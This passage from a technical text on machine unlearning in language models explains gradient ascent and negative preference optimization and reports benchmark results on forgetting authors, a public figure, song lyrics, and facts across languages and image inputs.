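### Why gradient ascent collapses

Even without common words, gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, because the gradient grows as the model forgets. If the model gives a token probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to that token's raw output is $1-p$. The gradient is therefore 0.01 when the token's probability is 99 per cent, 0.5 when it is 50 per cent, and almost 1 when the model has practically forgotten the token.

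When gradient ascent is applied to a language model, the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's outputs has a limit, unlike that of squared error in forecasting, so the damage builds up more steadily. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) prove in *Negative Preference Optimization* that, for a simple classifier, gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps. Image classifiers use the same kind of loss, so the instability is not specific to text. It is worse in text because each example contributes many tokens, most of which the model needs for other text.

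On TOFU, when the model had to forget 1 per cent of the authors, gradient ascent came closest to the retrained model after six steps, then deteriorated sharply until the model produced gibberish. Stopping early would help, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that a developer could use to decide when to stop.

### How negative preference optimization limits the damage

Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that taught the spoken question-answering model to prefer refusals to private answers. Where DPO compares a preferred answer with a rejected one, NPO treats each answer in the forget set as rejected and has no preferred answer. With $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the original model's probability, the loss for one example is

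$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right), \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

where $\beta$ is a positive setting. The ratio $r$ starts at 1 and falls as the model forgets. Since $r^\beta$ is never negative, the loss cannot fall below zero, whereas the gradient ascent loss, $\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, can fall forever. Differentiating gives

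$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \underbrace{\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}}_{W}\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

This is the gradient ascent step multiplied by a weight $W$. At the start $r=1$, so $W=1$ and the two methods take the same step. As $r$ approaches zero, so does $W$.

Take an invented answer of 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 in the original model, and let $\beta = 0.1$. If every token's probability falls to 0.3, then $r = (1/3)^{20}$, $r^{\beta} = (1/3)^2 = 1/9$, and $W = (2/9)/(10/9) = 0.2$. The table follows the same answer further:

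| Probability of each token | Gradient ascent: loss | Gradient ascent: weight | NPO: loss | NPO: weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −2.1 | 1 | 13.9 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | −10.2 | 1 | 7.4 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | −24.1 | 1 | 2.1 | 0.20 |
| 0.09 | −48.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The choice of $\beta$ matters more for text than for a single label, because $r$ is the product of the changes in all the token probabilities. With $\beta = 1$, the weight would already be 0.0006 at a token probability of 0.6, and forgetting would nearly stop. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

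For the same simple classifier, Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves the weights a distance that grows only logarithmically with the number of steps, so the model still drifts, but far more slowly. When 5 per cent of the authors in TOFU had to be forgotten, only versions of NPO came statistically close to the retrained model. At 10 per cent, only NPO with a retaining loss did so while preserving most of the model's general ability.

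NPO applies the weight $W$ to the whole answer, so it doesn't separate the cities from the grammar. The retaining loss seems to help separate them. When Zhang and colleagues raised the weight on this loss from 0 to 2, the model came closer to the retrained one on the forgotten authors, and its general ability improved too. At a weight of 5, forgetting got worse again. The researchers suggest that the retaining loss preserves the usual sentence patterns while NPO removes the particular facts. A retrained model would behave similarly, giving a fluent answer with the wrong city.

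*Simplicity Prevails* criticises NPO for measuring progress against the original model. This can divide the unlearning effort badly between easy and hard examples. It also means that NPO's weighting of examples has little effect early on, when every weight is near 1. A successor, SimNPO, is designed to correct both problems.

### What language researchers kept from the image methods

The common objective has survived with little change. Sarwar and colleagues use it for models of images, text, video and audio, and they describe gradient methods, weight masks and teacher–student training across these modalities. The details of the forgetting term have changed more:

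| Image method | Fate in language models |
|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Still a baseline, but NPO and its successors offer a more stable alternative |
| NegGrad+ | Still in use, usually under the name "gradient difference" |
| Random labelling | The new "label" is a false answer or a refusal such as "I don't know" |
| SCRUB | An occasional baseline; many methods keep its retaining loss |
| Choosing which weights to change | Still in use, and researchers now also choose which tokens to forget |
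| Convolution Transpose | No counterpart, since text has no axes to swap |

*BLUR* (2025) applies SCRUB to language models, alongside gradient ascent and NPO. *FAME* (2025), a multilingual benchmark about fictional actors, includes a method that combines gradient ascent with a penalty, also used in SCRUB, for departing from the original model's predictions on the retain set. Zhang and colleagues argue against using SCRUB's forgetting term for language, because the model was fluent but wrong when its predictions were moderately far from the original ones, and produced gibberish when they were very far.

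### Comparisons with retrained language models

Developers can rarely retrain a large language model from scratch, but on TOFU they only need to repeat the fine-tuning without the data about the authors to be forgotten. The benchmark compares the unlearned and retrained models' answers with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of scores could come from the same distribution. The test's p-value is called forget quality, and a tiny value is strong evidence that the models differ.

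Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, give results for three multilingual models with 10 per cent of the authors to forget. For Llama 3, they were:

| Method | General ability | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.62 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 1 × 10⁻²² |
| Gradient difference | 0.59 | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| NPO | 0.23 | 0.029 |
| FLAT | 0.61 | 0.084 |
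| UNLEARN | 0.60 | 0.257 |

FLAT uses only the forget set. UNLEARN is an earlier method by Lizzo and Heck that works much like their QR-Erase.

Gradient difference kept most of the model's ability, but the evidence that the resulting model differed from the retrained one was even stronger than for the original model. By this measure, gradient difference did worse than no unlearning, as NegGrad+ did in forecasting. NPO greatly reduced the model's ability, which is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that NPO needs a retaining loss. Lizzo and Heck do not mention using one.

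UNLEARN was the only method above their threshold of 0.1 on all three models. But Zhang and colleagues use 0.05, and by that standard FLAT also passes on all three, with slightly higher general ability than UNLEARN on each. A p-value is also a poor measure of distance because it depends on the number of questions. Forgetting 1 per cent of the authors gives 40 questions and forgetting 10 per cent gives 400, so the same small difference is easier to detect at 10 per cent. *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports that unlearning gets steadily harder as the forget set grows from 1 to 10 per cent, but the statistical test may account for part of that.

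### ShadowBench: removing the name but not the associations

Facts about a famous person are much more deeply embedded than TOFU's because they recur throughout the pretraining data. Maharjan and Liu (2026) tried to remove knowledge of Elon Musk from two language models in *ShadowBench*, using a forget set of 300 questions and answers. They then tested the models with multiple-choice questions that never name him. One question mentions the Hyperloop transport concept, and the correct option is about the company Neuralink, so the model has to connect two facts about an unnamed person.

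For the unlearning test, Maharjan and Liu kept only questions that the original model had solved by identifying the person, so the original model necessarily scores 100 per cent. They also recorded how often the person's name appeared in the model's written reasoning. Direct recall is a ROUGE score, which measures overlap with the correct wording. The other columns are percentages.

| Model and method | Direct recall | Indirect questions, Musk | Name in reasoning | Indirect questions, related entities |
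|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 0.311 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.272 | 58.4 | 93.5 | 76.8 |
| Gradient difference | 0.282 | 68.8 | 89.6 | 73.7 |
| NPO | 0.112 | 64.9 | 92.2 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, original | 0.288 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.099 | 38.9 | 0 | 48.4 |
| Gradient difference | 0.104 | 40.0 | 2.5 | 52.0 |
| NPO | 0.130 | 35.0 | 36.4 | 36.5 |

(Gradient difference and NPO also had a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions.)

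After NPO, Qwen3-8B lost most of its direct recall, yet it still answered about two thirds of the indirect questions and wrote Musk's name in 92 per cent of its reasoning. The name seems to help the model find the answer. When Maharjan and Liu told Qwen not to mention the name, its accuracy fell to 63 per cent on 50 questions it had previously answered correctly, though the instruction itself may have disrupted some of the reasoning.

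The evidence of direct forgetting is weaker for the other two methods, gradient ascent and gradient difference. They hardly changed Qwen's direct recall score, but they greatly lowered the probability of the correct answers, the measure that Maharjan and Liu emphasise.

Llama-3-8B appears to have forgotten more, but its scores on related entities also fell to between 37 and 52 per cent. After NPO, it did almost equally badly on Musk and on the entities it should have remembered. Maharjan and Liu picked the final models that forgot the most while keeping perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, below 100. The original models scored about 5, so this rule allowed a lot of damage and may have contributed to these results.

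When the NPO test was repeated with other people, the names of famous people appeared in more than 74 per cent of the reasoning. The names of obscure people never appeared, but the models still answered 60 to 90 per cent of the indirect questions about them. Some associations evidently do not depend on the model naming the person.

All of these scores use the original model for comparison. According to *Erased, but Not Gone*, this comparison shows how much a model has changed but not whether it has changed in the right way. The 300 forget-set answers were newly written by another language model, so retraining without them would leave all the pretraining knowledge in place. The right comparison for testing whether knowledge was removed would be a model trained without any text about Musk, which nobody has. Even that model might link some of the facts through articles about his companies. ShadowBench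 therefore gives good evidence that these methods did not remove the knowledge, but it does not show that they failed to delete the influence of particular documents.

### CleanSlate: choosing what to forget

Maharjan and Liu had to create their own forget set, and a developer asked to stop a model from reproducing a song would have to do the same. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) study what to put in the forget set, using CleanSlate, a benchmark of 50 books and 4,616 songs from the Billboard charts.

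A song's lyrics can appear in many documents. Five-word sequences found in one training collection covered 94 per cent of the lyrics of "Never Gonna Give You Up", and 25-word sequences covered 56 per cent. The matches came from at least 147 documents. On the web, the lyrics appear in places such as a computer program, a newspaper report and a restaurant review. Matching text can also be older than the song. About a fifth of "Red Terror" by The Weeknd matched a collection that predates it, because the lyrics quote a poem from 1910.

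For each test, Jha and colleagues chose 50 works that a model could reproduce and built a forget set in one of several ways:

- **Keyword search** finds documents with similar words in a pretraining collection or in a smaller collection used later in training.
- **Exact matching** finds passages that share exact strings with the work.
- **Target text** uses the very passages on which the model will be tested. This is a stress test, since the search for relevant documents is no longer necessary.

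They ran three unlearning methods on each forget set. SimNPO is the successor to NPO, UNDIAL trains the model on adjusted versions of its own predictions, and RMU disturbs the model's internal representations of the forget set. The main measure counts passages for which the model, given 100 characters, assigns a probability of at least 0.001 to the exact next 100. The table shows the percentage reduction in such passages, averaged over three models, first for the requested works and then for works that should have stayed unchanged.

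| Forget set | SimNPO | UNDIAL | RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search, pretraining collection | 10.5 / 18.7 | 98.2 / 83.5 | 32.8 / 35.5 |
| Keyword search, later collection | 6.8 / 20.1 | 92.9 / 86.5 | 37.4 / 48.2 |
| Exact matching | 7.9 / 20.6 | 84.5 / 79.0 | 34.8 / 44.3 |
| Target text | 100.0 / 84.9 | 100.0 / 84.1 | 67.5 / 66.1 |

SimNPO removed about a tenth of the requested passages when the forget set came from a keyword search, and all of them when the forget set was the target text. UNDIAL worked well with every forget set. Benchmarks with different forget sets could therefore rank the methods quite differently. Results also varied by model. With SimNPO and the first keyword search, the reduction was 39 per cent on Gemma-3-12B and 1 per cent on OLMo-3-7B.

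Every combination in the table that made the requested works hard to reproduce did the same to most of the others. Jha and colleagues suggest that works share supporting text. That is plausible for common phrases, but it seems unlikely to explain an 84 per cent reduction in unrelated songs and books. The models may also have learned to stop continuing any passage word for word. Every forget set consisted of 100-character openings followed by the next 100 characters, the same format as the test. Using different formats for training and testing could help distinguish these explanations.

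The forget set also affected how much the methods damaged general abilities. With the target text, SimNPO lowered the average score on six general tests by 5.1 points, while UNDIAL left it almost unchanged. RMU lowered it by 5.9 points with the target text but by 12.7 to 20.5 points with the forget sets from searches, possibly because those sets include more unrelated writing. They also differ in size, so some models received many more training steps than others.

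Jha and colleagues did not retrain any models without the selected text. Liu and colleagues' experiment suggests that such retraining would leave some passages intact, especially if the search missed partial copies.

### Facts in other languages

The same fact can also be available in another language. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5-7B the facts in one language, used DPO to make it prefer a refusal in the same or another language, then asked about the facts. The score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects whether the answer has the same meaning as the correct one. The table shows how much it changed when the questions were in the language in which the model had learned the facts:

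| Language of the facts | Score before | Unlearned in English | In German | In Turkish | In Russian | In Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | −90 | −17 | −16 | −13 | −7 |
| German | 90 | −41 | −86 | −8 | −10 | −3 |
| Turkish | 99 | −55 | −29 | −95 | −16 | −17 |
| Russian | 95 | −10 | −11 | −3 | −90 | −6 |
| Chinese | 82 | 0 | +2 | +6 | +2 | −77 |

Unlearning worked well in the language it was done in and much less well in any other. Unlearning in English removed over half of the score for the facts in Turkish, but unlearning in Turkish removed only a sixth of the score for the facts in English. The facts, network, task and measure stayed the same, so the language must be responsible for these differences.

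Xiang and colleagues report the strongest transfer between languages that share a script and a family. Their results suggest that script matters more than family. Unlearning in English affected facts in Turkish, which shares only its script with English, over five times as much as facts in Russian, which shares only its family. The very large amount of English in the pretraining data may also contribute.

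Lizzo and Heck provide a cleaner test of script by writing the same Hindi and Chinese sentences in Latin letters. They used UNLEARN in English and compared the results with retrained models. The table gives the forget quality, for which they require more than 0.1:

| Test language | Llama 3 | Aya 23 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.315 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.248 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.263 |
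| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 | 0.149 |
| Hindi in its own script | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Chinese in Latin letters | not tested | 0.153 |
| Chinese in its own script | not tested | 0.046 |

Forgetting carried over from English to every language written in Latin letters, but not to the two written in their own scripts. This may be because an author's name has the same or similar tokens in English and romanized Hindi, which would fit ShadowBench's evidence that names help models retrieve facts. Forgetting carried over much less from Hindi to English. After unlearning in Hindi, Llama 3 passed the test in Hindi but scored only 0.002 in English.

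*Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) likewise reports that forgetting mostly stays within one language, with partial transfer between similar ones such as English and French. Lizzo and Heck's results for Spanish and Italian look more complete, but they used a different method and a statistical threshold instead of a change in accuracy.

The changes inside the model may explain why transfer is so limited. Xiang and colleagues found that unlearning left the early and middle layers, where different languages have similar representations, largely intact. It mainly altered the later layers, which turn those representations into words. They also restored much of the apparently forgotten knowledge without further training, so unlearning had suppressed many of the facts rather than removed them.

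### Models that read text and images

A model that accepts both text and images can be asked for a fact in another way. Someone can ask where a singer was born by giving the singer's name or by showing the model a photograph. Research from July 2026 on three such models found that forgetting carries over from one kind of input to the other, but unevenly and incompletely.

The asymmetry that *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?* found, mentioned earlier, was large. The researchers tested another model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on facts about 250 real people, places, films and other subjects, with different images for unlearning and testing. With NPO applied to all the weights, the percentages of correct answers were:

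| Unlearned with | Tested with text | Tested with text and images |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 85.1 | 82.6 |
| Text | 49.8 | 71.0 |
| Text and images | 62.9 | 45.2 |

After unlearning with text, the model's accuracy fell by 35 points on text questions but only 12 on questions with images. Unlearning with images transferred better, lowering accuracy on text questions by 22 points. As in ShadowBench, the knowledge came from pretraining, so there was no retrained model for comparison.

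How the model first learned a fact also seems to affect unlearning. Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, taught Gemma-3-4b the names of 100 invented people from either written descriptions or photographs. Gradient ascent was hard to tune and did too much damage, so they used a form of random labelling, training the model to give each person a different name. Forgetting was about even across descriptions and photographs when they unlearned a name through the same kind of input the model had learned it from, and uneven otherwise.

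This seems to conflict with the result for Qwen3-VL-8B, where text unlearning worked poorly on images. But a model probably learns about a famous singer from both articles and captioned photographs, whereas Gemma had only one source for each name. If so, unlearning through text alone would leave what the model had learned from photographs, just as removing one web page leaves other pages that support the same fact.
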